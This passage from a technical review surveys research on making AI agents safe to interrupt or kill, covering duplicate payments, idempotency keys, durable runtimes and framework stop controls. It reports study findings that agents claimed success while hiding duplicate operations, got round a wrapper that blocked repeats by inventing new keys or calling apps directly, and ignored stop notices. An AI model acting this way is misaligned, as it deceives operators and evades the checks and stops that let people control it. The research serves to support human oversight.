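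The remaining duplicates came from agents that didn't keep the key constant. With keys available everywhere, agents resent a request that was still in flight 490 times:

- In 432 cases, they reused the original key, and none of these produced a duplicate.
- In 56 cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68 percent produced a duplicate.
- In 2 cases, the agent changed the key, and both produced a duplicate.

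LIMBO's agents changed a key far less often than the agents in the Rubicon preprint, which did so in 29 of 66 recoveries. One likely reason is that LIMBO never crashes the agent, so the first request and its key are still in the conversation when the model writes the second request. A crash can erase them. The models and tasks also differed, so comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of the crash.

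### Duplicates reported as success

An operator can't rely on the agent to mention a duplicate operation. Li's main experiment produced 1,279 episodes with at least one duplicate, and in 90 percent of them the agent reported the task as completed. The final report had a place to list uncertain operations, but in 80 percent of the 1,279 episodes the agent completed the report and left that list empty.

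In the Rubicon preprint, Trofimov and Novikov report finding the same problem in 30 live runs. They also report that the automatic scoring of τ²-bench, a benchmark for conversational agents, accepted a refund that the agent had made twice. A scorer that checks only whether the customer got the refund would miss the second one, so a good benchmark score is weak evidence that an agent handles interruptions safely.

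### Failures in the agents' own code

Li chose which requests would fail and how, so LIMBO can't measure how often agents do harm after failures that arise in ordinary work. Trofimov and Novikov looked for such failures in recorded runs of AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, such as shopping, email and payments. Agents in AppWorld act by writing blocks of Python code, and a single block might add a product to a cart, save an address and place an order. If the order fails, the product and address remain saved, and the agent has to decide what to do about them when it rewrites the block.

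An ordinary programming error can cause this, even without a lost message or a crash. The agent can in principle look up which steps worked.

In 13,988 runs, Trofimov and Novikov found about 1,900 blocks that had failed after at least one write (a call that changes stored data). In 71 percent of these cases, the agent's new code repeated those writes. Repeating a write isn't always harmful, so they randomly sampled 100 failures from models released before 2025 and 100 from models released in 2025 or 2026. They replayed each run and saved the apps' databases before the failed block, after it, and at the end of the run.

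The databases confirmed that 145 of the 200 blocks had taken partial effect. The recovery (everything the agent did after the failure) could be judged for 143 of those. Thirty recoveries did harm, meaning they made a change the task did not allow.

| Kind of harm | Recoveries |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated something it had already done | 20 |
| The agent made a new but wrong change, such as ordering the wrong product | 6 |
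| The agent deleted something that existed before and had nothing to do with the task | 4 |

None of the agents had repaired the damage by the end of the run. Older models accounted for nearly three quarters of the failures but only half of the sample, so Trofimov and Novikov weighted the results. They estimated that 24.6 percent of such recoveries do harm, with a 95 percent interval from 15.6 to 34.4 percent.

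A third of the harmful recoveries did not involve duplicates. An idempotency key can't stop an agent from placing a first order for the wrong product. A simple detector for repeated calls caught 75 percent of the duplications in the sample but only 41 percent of all harm. LIMBO's ledger tracks damage to unrelated records, but its main results concern duplicates.

Some of this harm might have happened anyway, because agents also order wrong products when no tool call fails. Trofimov and Novikov had no comparison group of uninterrupted runs and don't claim that the failure caused every error. They used two language models to label the outcomes, and the models agreed on whether there was a harmful action in 169 of 200 cases. One of the researchers checked 60 of the cases where the models agreed and confirmed their label in 59.

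The sample is weak evidence about current models. Only 9 of the 200 failures came from models released in 2026, and more than half of the confirmed cases came from a single configuration of gpt-oss-20b, a small model. The older models did harm in 30 percent of cases and the newer ones in 15 percent, but the newer group is almost entirely gpt-oss-20b. Nearly all the confirmed cases also involved the shopping app.

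### Keys that the model makes up

Trofimov and Novikov also tested whether idempotency keys would have helped. They picked 17 of the failures, replayed each run up to the failure, and let gpt-oss-20b continue. A wrapper, a layer of software between the agent and the apps, prompted the model to label each write with an identifier, then used that identifier as the idempotency key.

The agent did harm in 6 of the 17 continuations without the wrapper and in 5 with it. It often bypassed the wrapper by calling the apps directly, but with those direct calls blocked, it still did harm in 7. The test was too small for these differences to be meaningful.

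The wrapper failed because the model gave the same operation a new identifier each time. In another version, the researchers assigned the identifiers for the earlier calls. The wrapper rejected three attempts to repeat completed work, and each time the model got past it by choosing a new identifier.

This seems to contradict LIMBO, where agents reused the key in most cases. But most of LIMBO's agents used far more capable models. They were also repeating a single request that had just failed, while the agent in the pilot was rewriting a whole block of code and had to match new lines to old ones. The pilot also used only one prompt, and a better one might have led to more reuse.

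The software could instead identify a request by its contents and refuse an exact repeat. Trofimov and Novikov calculated how this would have worked in the recorded runs, using stricter and looser definitions of "exact". It would have blocked all the harmful writes in 14 to 18 of the 30 recoveries that did harm. But it would also have blocked writes that the task required in 30 recoveries, most of them harmless. For example, an agent that empties a cart may need to put the same product back in, and the software would refuse that request.

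### One retry decision at a time

LIMBO scores the effects of an agent's requests, so a reckless retry counts as a success if the first request happened to be lost. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) scores the decision itself. It treats a retry as justified only if a valid key protects it, or if there is proof that the first attempt has ended without taking effect and can't take effect later.

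In each test, a model is given a timed-out request and a lookup that found nothing, and makes one decision, such as retrying, waiting, or leaving the matter unresolved. The researchers work out the result for three possible histories: the request failed, it is still in flight, or it succeeded but the records lag behind. A retry without the original key creates a duplicate in two of the three. The researchers collected 1,728 decisions on four software tasks, such as opening an issue or publishing a release.

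In one part of the study, the prompt explained exactly how keys work and gave the original key. Some prompts also mentioned a second, useless key. The description of the second key strongly affected GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

| How the prompt described the useless key | Retried with the right key | Retried with the wrong key | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
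| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 | 19 |

Three similar phrasings of each description gave the same pattern. Retries were correct 113 times out of 120 with neutral wording and 27 times out of 120 with wording that called it a recovery key. Two related models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, chose the right key every time in the original test. Capable models can evidently follow clearly stated rules for keys, but a misleading label in a tool's output can make some of them choose the wrong key.

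In the other part of the study, the models had no key and were told little about how reliable the lookup was. GPT-5.6 Terra retried in more than 90 percent of decisions and GPT-5.4 in roughly three quarters, but none of these retries met the standard for a justified retry. Liu and colleagues don't treat them as errors, because the prompt hadn't warned that the original request might still take effect. Both models' retry rates were 17 to 27 percentage points lower when "retry" was listed first. This effect appeared mainly in two of the four tasks, and its cause is unclear.

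Testing a single decision can also make a model look more careful than it is over a whole task. In one supporting test, GPT-5.6 Sol left the matter unresolved in all 128 decisions, but in LIMBO it duplicated 65 percent of the requests still in flight. Liu and colleagues note that the tasks and settings differ, and that a model can decline to retry at one step and then resend the request later. They also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which many real agents use.

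### Software that checks before it retries

If a model can't be relied on to check whether an action went through, the software around it can check instead. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a wrapper that looks up the result after an unclear failure and retries only if the action is missing. The wrapper also attaches a key to each request. The researchers tested it with one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated tasks, which were activating a customer's account and recording an invoice. They did 300 runs at three levels of faults, half with the wrapper and half without.

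At the highest level, the wrapper cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72 to 20 percent on the customer task and from 76 to 20 percent on the invoice task. At the lowest level, it cut the shares from 20 and 32 percent to zero. Two of the six comparisons in the paper's table narrowly miss the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, although the paper calls the reduction significant in every setting.

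The comparison also favours the wrapper because the prompt for the other agents told them to retry without checking and to leave out keys. Li tested a similar wrapper in LIMBO on agents that were free to check for themselves. It changed the share of episodes without duplicates or missing work by at most one percentage point for the three stronger models, and raised it from 59 to 62 percent for the weakest. A wrapper that checks first seems useful mainly for models that don't already check.

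Retrying can itself do harm. In a separate test, Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compared three versions of their agent. Duplicates occurred in 42 percent of runs when the agent retried blindly, 28 percent when it checked first and retried if needed, and 20 percent when it checked but never retried. Slightly more tasks also succeeded with the last version. The test was small, so the two versions that checked may be equally good, but the results don't suggest that retrying helped.

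Li also found that a wrapper can make a strong model less careful. When one wrapper included a notice that it would check before any repeat, GPT-6 Sol asked the human operator less often and relied on the check, which can't detect a request still in flight. The model's duplicate rate for such requests rose from 50 to 71 percent.

### What simulated services leave untested

All these experiments used simulated services, and nobody has measured how often requests to real ones stay in flight after a timeout. The 56 percent in LIMBO is the duplicate rate when a request does stay in flight. If that happens after one timeout in a thousand, duplicates are a minor problem for most users, though perhaps not for a company that sends millions of payments. The success rates for waiting depend on the length of the delays, which Li chose himself.

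The simulated idempotency keys may also be more reliable than real ones. RetryBench assumes that the service keeps keys for 24 hours but never tests a retry after they expire, and LIMBO's tasks end within minutes or hours, so neither shows what an agent does after a service has deleted its key.

LIMBO, RetryBench and the tests of the wrapper never killed an agent, which is the biggest gap for an operator who wants to kill one. They withheld or falsified a reply while the agent kept running with its conversation intact. Zheng and colleagues' ten restores and the crashes in the Rubicon preprint come closer to a hard kill, but both studies are small. A killed agent also loses whatever its software had not yet saved, so after a restart the model may have no record of sending a request and therefore no reason to look for one.

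## Tool interfaces and runtimes for agents that may be killed at any step

A restarted model may have no record of its last request, so the runtime has to keep one. The runtime is the software that calls the model, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. It is an ordinary program, so it can use the same logs, keys and recovery procedures as a database or a payment service.

### Sorting the tools

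What a runtime can do after a kill depends on which tool it was using, so developers need to sort the tools in advance.

| Class | Example | If the runtime can't tell whether the call took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Look up an invoice | Call the tool again |
| Repeatable | Mark invoice 1043 as paid | Call it again, with a version check if others can change the record |
| Keyed | Pay through a service that accepts idempotency keys | Send the same request with the same key |
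| Compensable | Reserve a refundable hotel room | Look for the reservation, then keep or cancel it |
| None of these | Send an email | Look for a trace of it, and otherwise ask a person |

In the last two rows, the runtime also needs a way to look up what happened. In LIMBO, Li gave every tool a machine-readable description that specifies the function that looks up a result, the delay before new records appear, the fields that identify what a request was for, and any compensating action. Only the recovery software, not the agent, could read these descriptions.

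The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) calls the de facto standard for finding and calling tools, provides much less information. A March 2026 post on the MCP blog lists four hints that a tool can carry: whether it only reads, whether it can destroy data, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it deals with the outside world. The defaults are cautious, so a tool without hints is treated as one that changes things, may destroy data and is unsafe to repeat.

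MCP doesn't enforce the hints, so a tool labelled idempotent may still charge a customer twice. The reference page *Class ToolAnnotations* warns clients never to base decisions on hints from untrusted servers. Even an accurate hint leaves out whether the tool accepts an idempotency key, how long the service keeps the key and how to look up a result. The hints may change, since an interest group described on the Model Context Protocol site counts six proposals to revise them.

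As introduced in November 2025, MCP's Tasks feature for slow calls lets a server answer a request with a task identifier, which the client can use to check progress and collect the result later. A runtime that saved the identifier can still do this after a restart. But the server creates the identifier, so a runtime killed before saving it can't use it to find the task. Repeating the call may then start the work again, because the feature doesn't make the work itself idempotent.

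### Record, send, record again

Suppose the model decides to pay invoice 1043. The runtime then takes these steps:

1. It checks that the agent still has permission to make the payment.
2. It creates an action number and an idempotency key, writes them to its log with the exact request and the time, and waits until the record is durable.
3. It marks the action as in flight, also durably.
4. It sends the request.
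5. It saves the reply in the log and then shows it to the model.

After a crash, the runtime reads the log and tries to settle every action without a recorded result. It does this before it calls the model or starts any new action.

The mark in step 3 matters most for tools without keys. If the log contains an email but no mark, the email was never sent, and the runtime can safely send it. If the mark is there, the email may already have been sent. A payment with a key doesn't need the mark, because resending it is safe either way.

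The runtime saves the reply before passing it to the model because the model might otherwise act on information that a crash then erases. It reconciles before calling the model because a restarted model whose context doesn't include the pending payment could propose it again, and the runtime would treat the proposal as a new action with a new key.

The runtime creates the idempotency key because models sometimes omit or change it. In LIMBO, Li tested software that attached the keys for the agent. With keys available on every request, agents performed each operation exactly once in 99 percent of episodes. Without those extra keys, even a hypothetical recovery program that could see requests still in flight reached 87 percent, because it couldn't prevent the network from delivering a request twice.

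### The invoice at every kill point

The table below applies this design to the original invoice job, with its payment, ledger entry and receipt. The payment service stores keys for 24 hours and lets the runtime look up payments. The ledger and the action log share one database. The mail server doesn't accept keys, but it has a Sent folder.

| When the kill comes | On disk | Outside | What recovery does | Settled? |
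|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment record is durable | The job | Nothing | Calls the model again | Yes |
| After the record, before the in-flight mark | The payment request and its key | Nothing | Sends the payment | Yes |
| After the mark, before the reply is on disk, with a restart within 24 hours | The request, the key and the mark | Paid, unpaid or still in flight | Resends the request with the same key | Yes |
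| At the same point, with a restart after 24 hours | The request, the key and the mark | Paid, unpaid or still in flight | Looks up the payment | **Unresolved** unless the payment turns up |
| After the payment result is on disk, before the email's in-flight mark | The result, the ledger entry and a pending receipt | Paid | Sends the receipt | Yes |
| After the email's in-flight mark, before its result is on disk | The same, plus the mark | Paid, with a receipt sent, unsent or on its way | Searches the Sent folder | **Unresolved** unless the receipt turns up |
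| After the email result is on disk | Everything | Paid, one receipt | Nothing | Yes |
| During recovery | The same as before recovery, or further along | Any of the above | Starts recovery again | As in the row that applies |

The case in the fifth row relies on a single transaction that saves the payment result, the ledger entry and the note about the receipt. The case in the fourth row can be resolved if the payment service guarantees that no request stays in flight for more than a day.

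When the runtime can't tell whether an email was sent, developers have to decide in advance whether sending it twice or not at all would be less harmful. A second receipt is a nuisance, so the runtime can send it again. If the email told a warehouse to ship goods, it would be better to ask a person.

Several of these recoveries send a request. If an operator killed the agent because the invoice looked fraudulent, the runtime should look up the payment without resending it, because resending with an idempotency key would make the payment if it hadn't already gone through. A service that accepts keys but offers no lookup is therefore enough to resume work, but not to find out what a stopped agent did.

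### Xu's fault-injection study

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested a runtime much like this. It checks permission, reserves an action in a durable log, marks it as in flight, and sends it with a key. After a crash, it queries the service to find out what happened. It also seals its records so that later tampering can be detected. Xu compared it with three simpler designs that neither kept a durable record of actions before sending them nor suppressed repeats, and with versions of the runtime that each lacked one group of safeguards.

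The tests used 96 saved responses from two models, covering 24 made-up cases. The actions were adding an alert, saving a ticket and changing a case's state. A local database stood in for the service and kept its own count of effects, separate from the runtime's log. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. More than half had no fault, and the rest covered ten kinds of fault, including crashes before and after the effect.

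| Runtime | Repeated effects | Unclear outcomes after a crash that followed the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 |
| Full design without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 |
| Each of the three simpler designs | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 |

These counts were the same on both platforms. A follow-up test with lost or delayed replies gave a similar result. The full design repeated effects in 0 of 100 trials, and each simpler design did so in 66 of 100. The simpler designs repeated every alert and ticket but none of the case changes, because a case could change only from the expected earlier state and the service therefore rejected the second request.

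The paper's title comes from the middle row of the table. Keys prevented every duplicate, but without reconciliation the runtime never confirmed that its action had succeeded. This is partly because Xu built the runtime to report an unfinished action as ambiguous instead of resending it. Under Li's second proof, resending with the same key would also have confirmed the action's success, provided the service returned the original result. Either way, the runtime has to contact the service after a crash.

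When Xu removed the action log and the functions that depend on it, keys still prevented duplicates, but the runtime had no finished record of the action in any of the 170 trials where it failed after the effect. Recovery succeeded in 200 of 300 trials, compared with 300 of 300 for the full design. Xu removed four functions at once, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

The full design cut speed to roughly one-seventh on both machines. The Linux machine completed 319 actions per second with no safeguards, 163 with a durable record of permissions and an ordinary log, and 42 with the full design. The Windows machine, which wrote to an external USB drive, completed 21, 12 and 3 in the same configurations. Checking permission before each action caused no measurable slowdown and blocked all 100 unauthorised actions, which the design without safeguards let through.

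The runtime also doesn't mark an action as complete until it has saved evidence of the result. When Xu made the evidence writes fail, 75 of 100 trials remained unresolved. The runtime had already sent the request by then, so leaving the action incomplete didn't prevent its effect and meant only that the runtime couldn't confirm it.

This preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its sole author, Xu, did not publish the data or code with it. Xu also built the runtime, the rivals it was compared with, and the test service. All the trials reuse the same 24 cases, so they provide much less independent evidence than 7,513 independent trials would, and the agreement between the Windows and Linux results is not an independent replication. Because the trials used saved responses, they also didn't test whether a model would change its keys when writing a new request after a crash, as agents did in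 other experiments.

### Holding effects back until the task is whole

Recording each action lets the runtime finish an interrupted task, but the task stays half done between the kill and the recovery. Another approach is to delay real-world changes until the whole task is ready.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that stages everything an agent does. File changes go into a shadow copy, which the agent sees as if it were real. Messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox. At the end, the runtime checks the task as a whole, writes a list of the changes it is about to make, copies the files into place and releases the messages. If the check fails, it discards the shadow copy and everything in the outbox.

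After a crash, Cordon uses the state in its log to determine how to recover. It cancels a task that had not begun running commands. If a command had been running, it flags the task for manual review, because it can't determine how far the command got. If Cordon had already written the final list, it compares the list with the files and either finishes copying or rolls back. It resends a message that may have gone out only if there is evidence that the earlier attempt failed.

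Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each contained a risky combination of steps, such as reading a password and later sending a summary that included it. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. The team designed the workflows around the kind of risk Cordon looks for, which makes the perfect score less impressive. When a person approved every risky action, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26.

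The paper also reports undoing five failed tasks, three times each. Cordon restored the files in about 4 milliseconds, and the work could continue in all 15 trials. Restoring files with the version-control tool Git typically left 73 differences behind and failed every time, because Git ignores files that it doesn't track. Cordon was still running during these tests. The paper describes the crash rules but reports no experiment that kills Cordon partway through a commit.

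Staging every action can leave an agent without information it needs for the next step. For example, a flight booking that has only been staged has no booking number to give the hotel. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats actions differently depending on whether the runtime can undo or delay them. In the paper's holiday example, Atomix makes the flight, hotel and car reservations immediately and cancels them if the task fails. It holds back the confirmation email and tells the agent that the email is queued. It also delays the final commit until earlier work on the same reservations has finished, so that two agents can't act on outdated information.

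A test of Atomix checked whether emails were sent from 500 tasks that later failed or were dropped in favour of another plan. Atomix sent none. Two older techniques also sent none, but they needed more code for each tool. A saga, which can only compensate for an action afterwards, sent 400, and a system that restored checkpoints and retried sent 200. All the systems delivered the 500 emails from tasks that succeeded.

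The advantage was smaller on ordinary recovery. In a simulated shop where 30 percent of tool calls failed, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, compared with 16 for restoring checkpoints and at most 2 for the other methods.

Atomix depends on correct labels. When the team deliberately labelled the email tool as not irreversible, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails went out. Leaving out a compensation or naming too few of the affected records also caused errors, while naming too many only made agents wait longer. If a task ends with two irreversible actions, the second can fail after the first has gone out, and no runtime can prevent that unless the services cooperate.

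Mohammadi and colleagues tested how Atomix handles kills, but only in unit tests on a local database. They killed the program at four points around an action, 50 times at each point. No kill led to a duplicated effect, but the action was lost all 100 times the kill came before it ran, including the 50 times Atomix had already logged it. The paper doesn't claim full crash-safe exactly-once behaviour.

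Coding agents mostly change files, and those changes are easier to hold back. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents BranchFS, a file system that gives an agent its own view of a folder. When the agent first changes a file, BranchFS copies the file into a branch and leaves the original unchanged. Several agents can try different solutions in separate branches. When the first agent commits, BranchFS copies its changes into the original folder and invalidates the other branches.

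Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000. Committing a kilobyte of changes took about as long, and a megabyte took 2.1 milliseconds. If an operator kills an agent before it commits, the original folder is unchanged and the agent's branch can be discarded.

BranchFS doesn't hold back network requests, so an email that an agent sends from inside a branch goes out. It also ignores `fsync` until the commit. A database inside a branch therefore loses the protection of its write-ahead log, and after a power cut it is safer to discard the branch than to resume from it. The commit applies deletions and then copies the changed files. Wang and Zheng call it atomic but report no test that interrupts it. They have also proposed, but not built, a system call that would reliably end every process in a branch. Without such a mechanism, a killed agent's child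 processes can keep running.

A tool can also preview an action before executing it. In Pan and Hou's design, the preview reports what would change. Tools with irreversible effects must offer a preview and may need a person's approval. The system saves the parameters of a request awaiting approval, so the model need not write them again after a restart. A commercial system with 85 tools uses this design.

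A kill during the preview or the wait for approval has no external effect. A kill during execution leaves it unclear whether the action took effect, and the published protocol doesn't fully handle this case. It checks results only after an execution that is known to have finished. After an error, it returns to a state from which the agent can execute again without checking. Retrying this way is safe only if the caller saved the idempotency key and reuses it.

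| Design | After a kill before the commit | After a kill during the commit |
|---|---|---|
| Cordon | Nothing staged has taken effect, but a half-run command needs review | Files can be finished or rolled back, and some messages may have gone out |
| Atomix | Held-back actions have not happened, but reservations may need cancelling | Some irreversible actions may have gone out and others not |
| BranchFS | The original folder is unchanged | Untested |
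| Preview and execute | Nothing has changed | The outcome is ambiguous without a key or a lookup |

With each design, a kill can do damage only during the commit. For file changes, a log can make the commit safe too. For messages and payments, the runtime still needs the records and keys described earlier.

### When a kill at any step is harmless

An operator can kill an agent at any step without corrupting its data, losing work or repeating it if the following conditions hold:

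- Every action that changes something passes through the runtime. An agent that can send its own requests from a command line can bypass the log.
- The runtime durably saves the exact request, and any key, before sending it.
- Every outside action is safe to repeat, or the runtime can reliably find out whether it happened. Keys have to last longer than the longest interruption, and lookups need a known limit on how long a request can stay in flight.
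- The people and programs that can see the unfinished task can tolerate it in that state until someone resumes or cancels it.
- Recovery meets the same conditions, since an operator or a power cut can interrupt it too.

If an action has no record, the runtime never sent it. If it has a record but no result, the runtime can safely repeat it or look up its outcome. If it has a result, the runtime skips it. These cases cover a kill at any moment, including during recovery. They don't cover requests that take effect after the stop, or supervising software that restarts the agent against the operator's wishes.

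Many coding tasks can meet these conditions, because an agent can work in a branch and have its changes checked before they reach anyone else. So can payments through a service that offers idempotency keys and a lookup. Three kinds of task can't, however well the runtime is engineered.

Some services support neither keys nor lookups, like one of the social media platforms in LIMBO. After a kill, the runtime can't tell whether an announcement is online, and a person may not be able to either. The company can switch to a service that supports keys or lookups, or accept that it will sometimes post twice or not at all.

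Irreversible messages can cause problems even if each is sent exactly once. Suppose an agent is negotiating a price with a supplier by email. It can't hold its messages until the task is done, because it needs the supplier's replies. If an operator kills the agent after it has made an offer, the supplier may accept without anyone at the company expecting the reply. A colleague can use a complete log to take over the negotiation, but the offer still stands.

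Half-finished work can also mislead people even when every record is correct. An agent might tell customers that a fault is fixed and then be stopped before it installs the repair. Sending the announcement last would avoid this, but other tasks have no safe order. An agent that upgrades a server may have to switch off an alarm first, and a kill during the upgrade leaves the server unwatched. The agent can limit that time with a lease, muting the alarm for 30 minutes instead of indefinitely so that the alarm comes back on by itself.

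### What the protection costs

Xu measured the drop to one-seventh of the speed on a runtime that did almost nothing except record actions. On the slower Windows machine, the full design added about 91 milliseconds to the median action, which would barely slow an agent that waits five seconds for its model. The increase at the 95th percentile was 1.3 seconds. In Cordon's tests, excluding the wait for human approval, waiting for the model took more than 60 percent of the running time and Cordon's own work took 22 to 23 percent.

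Mohammadi and colleagues report an overhead of 7.7 microseconds per step for Atomix. A durable write took longer than that even on the fast enterprise drive that Poder tested, so the figure presumably excludes time spent waiting for the disk. The full overhead of durable records would noticeably slow a program that makes thousands of small changes per second, but not most agents.

The loss of availability is harder to avoid. If the log's disk fails, the runtime has to stop or carry on without records. Stopping before the next request is better for any agent that an operator may need to kill, because an unrecorded request could become a payment that nobody can trace. Failures after a request has gone out, as in Xu's 75 unresolved trials, require reconciliation once the disk works again. Someone must also handle the cases that software can't settle, and a company running thousands of agents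 may need staff for this.

If an agent can be killed safely at any step, the operator doesn't have to understand what it is doing before stopping it. If every kill risks a double payment or a half-changed database, a cautious operator will hesitate, or ask for a graceful shutdown that a malfunctioning program may ignore. As with microreboots, false alarms are tolerable when recovery is quick and loses little work. An operator can then reasonably kill an agent on suspicion alone when waiting for proof could allow much more damage than the kill would cause.

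The benefit seems well worth a fraction of a second per action for agents that handle money or customer data, but less clearly so for agents that only summarise documents, since they can start over. Companies can let an agent use read-only, repeatable and keyed tools freely, and require a person's approval for the few actions that a runtime can neither repeat nor look up. If the agent is killed during one of those actions, the approval won't settle whether the action took effect, but somebody will know which action to ask about.

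## Requests that take effect after the stop

Suppose an operator decides that the 500-dollar invoice is fraudulent and kills the agent that is paying it. The agent's log is complete and its data are safe. But the agent had sent the payment request two seconds earlier, and the request is waiting in a queue at the bank, which takes the money a minute later.

A killed process can still have effects because other programs and machines continue what it started. Besides requests in flight and child processes, it may have left a message in a durable queue, scheduled a job for that evening or passed part of the task to another agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which someone terminates a supervising agent but the agents it launched keep running unseen. It recommends passing the stop signal down to them.

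### What each kind of stop leaves running

| Method | What it does | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the agent to halt | Shows the model a message | The whole run, if the model ignores the message |
| Cancelling the run | Tells the framework to stop | Tools that are already running, and everything they have sent |
| Timing out | Makes the caller stop waiting after a deadline | The same |
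| Killing the process | Ends the program and all its threads | Child processes, remote jobs, queued messages and requests already sent |
| Withdrawing credentials | Makes the issuer reject the agent's access token | The process itself, work that services have already accepted, and any other tokens derived from the first |

A task may keep running after it is cancelled. *Airlock* (2026) compares the documented stop controls of several frameworks. Under the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, whoever receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". CrewAI's documentation describes no stop or cancel command, only limits on time and the number of steps.

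Asking an agent to stop is the weakest method. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave agents a routine check of a server's disk space, memory and load and, after the first or second command, inserted a notice telling them to stop. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini finished the task in all 40 trials, running about two and a half more commands on average. They acknowledged the notice every time it came as a message in the conversation, but never mentioned it when it came in a command's output. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80 percent of its trials.

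Munirathinam also tested software that ends the agent's loop as soon as the notice appears. It stopped all 120 runs across six models, compared with 23 percent when the models had to stop themselves. Newer models may stop themselves more often, but the software works whether or not they do. Ending the loop prevents the next tool call but may not stop one already running.

### Khan's test of six frameworks

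Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested what happens to tool calls when somebody pauses, cancels or times out a run. The tests use no language model, because the stop controls belong to the framework. Each test is a tiny program whose steps are ordinary functions, and a log entry stands in for an email or a payment. Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure, then checked when and how often each entry appeared.

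The tests check a contract with four rules:

- While a run waits for a person's approval, none of its guarded effects happens.
- A rejected effect never happens.
- Each effect happens at most once, even if the run stops and resumes.
- Once the caller has seen that the run was cancelled or timed out, no further effect happens.

No vendor formally promises to follow all of these rules. Khan inferred them from the names of the controls, their documentation and advice to developers, so a failure means that a control didn't behave as an operator would expect, which may not be a bug.

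| Framework | Effect during an approval pause | Effect after cancellation | Effect after a reported timeout | Step repeated on resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | Yes, from a worker thread | No | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Yes, from a worker thread | No | No |
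| CrewAI | No comparable control | Yes, from a worker thread | No, but see below | Not tested |
| LangGraph.js (LangGraph for JavaScript) | Yes | Yes, even without a thread | Yes | Yes |

The cancellation failures come from how the tools run. An asynchronous Python function hands back control whenever it waits for something, and the framework can stop it at that point. A function that never hands back control usually runs on a separate worker thread, which the framework can't interrupt. If the run is cancelled, the caller stops waiting, but the thread keeps running and may send an email a few seconds later. In JavaScript, even the asynchronous tool kept running after cancellation.

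A hard kill works better here because it ends all of the process's threads. If the thread hasn't sent the email by then, it never will. A message saying that the run was cancelled doesn't give the operator the same assurance.

The frameworks differ most on timeouts. Khan had to set the deadline from outside for LangGraph and Microsoft's framework, because the tested versions had no timeout for a whole run. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late tool had finished, so the caller waited past the deadline and the effect happened anyway. OpenAI's SDK doesn't allow a timeout on a tool it can't interrupt, which at least warns the developer.

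When resumed, both versions of LangGraph rerun the interrupted step from the beginning. If the step made a payment and then asked for approval of something else, the payment happens twice. The three frameworks without this problem record completed work.

The approval failure occurs when an action that needs approval shares a step with another action. Suppose an agent requests a refund that needs approval and sends an email in the same step. The framework pauses the refund but sends the email, so a person who then rejects the plan can't stop the email. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows to find the limits of the problem. All 577 effects scheduled in the same step as the approval happened during the pause, and none of the 694 scheduled later did.

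In tests of four real models on three tasks likely to trigger the problem, a request took effect after the stop in 215 of 1,200 runs. The problem seems to be rarer in ordinary work. On τ-bench's customer-service tasks, the two models tested usually made one change at a time, although GPT-4o sometimes requested two together. Khan also found 13 reports of related failures in public issue trackers, including two about cancelled runs that didn't stop.

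### What Temporal fixes

Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a durable execution system, and it fixed the repeated step. Even after a forced replay of the whole history, an activity that had finished before the approval request had run only once.

It did not fix the other failures. An activity running alongside the approval request took effect before anybody had decided, though Temporal's documentation never suggests that it would wait. An activity also took effect after its timeout. Cancellation worked only for an activity that sent heartbeats, which are regular messages to Temporal's server, because Temporal delivers the cancellation in its replies to them. A blocking activity without heartbeats finished after the caller had seen the cancellation. Temporal documents both behaviours, and something else has to stop a late activity.

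### A gate in front of every effect

Khan's repair is SoundGate, a small program that runs outside the agent's process. Before a tool does anything that affects the outside world, it sends the gate the run's identifier and an idempotency key. The gate then applies these rules in order:

1. If the operator has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this key for this run, refuse.
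3. If a person has rejected the request, refuse.
4. If the request needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool acts only if the gate releases the request. A thread that survives cancellation can keep computing, but the gate rejects its request to send its email. In Khan's tests, the gate blocked every failure found in the six frameworks and reduced the number of escaped effects in the runs with real models from 215 to zero.

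The gate decides in less than a microsecond, and the round trip to it takes about 53 microseconds. If the gate also saves its decisions to disk before answering, the median wait is 7 to 11 milliseconds. In that mode, it handled about 12,000 requests per second from 128 clients on one workstation. Khan also ran 20 τ-bench tasks through the gate with automatic approval. It released all 20 legitimate writes, adding about a millisecond to each in tasks that lasted over half a minute.

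Reduced availability is a larger drawback. If a tool can't reach the gate, it has to refuse to act, so an outage at the gate stops every agent that depends on it.

The guarantee also requires every outgoing request to pass through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect one tool, that tool's requests go out unchecked. Khan's stronger set-up uses the operating system to block all network traffic except to the gate, so a forgotten tool fails with an error instead of silently sending its email. However, most of the effects in the tests were log entries. A company that blocks traffic this way would also need a route for released requests to reach the bank or mail server.

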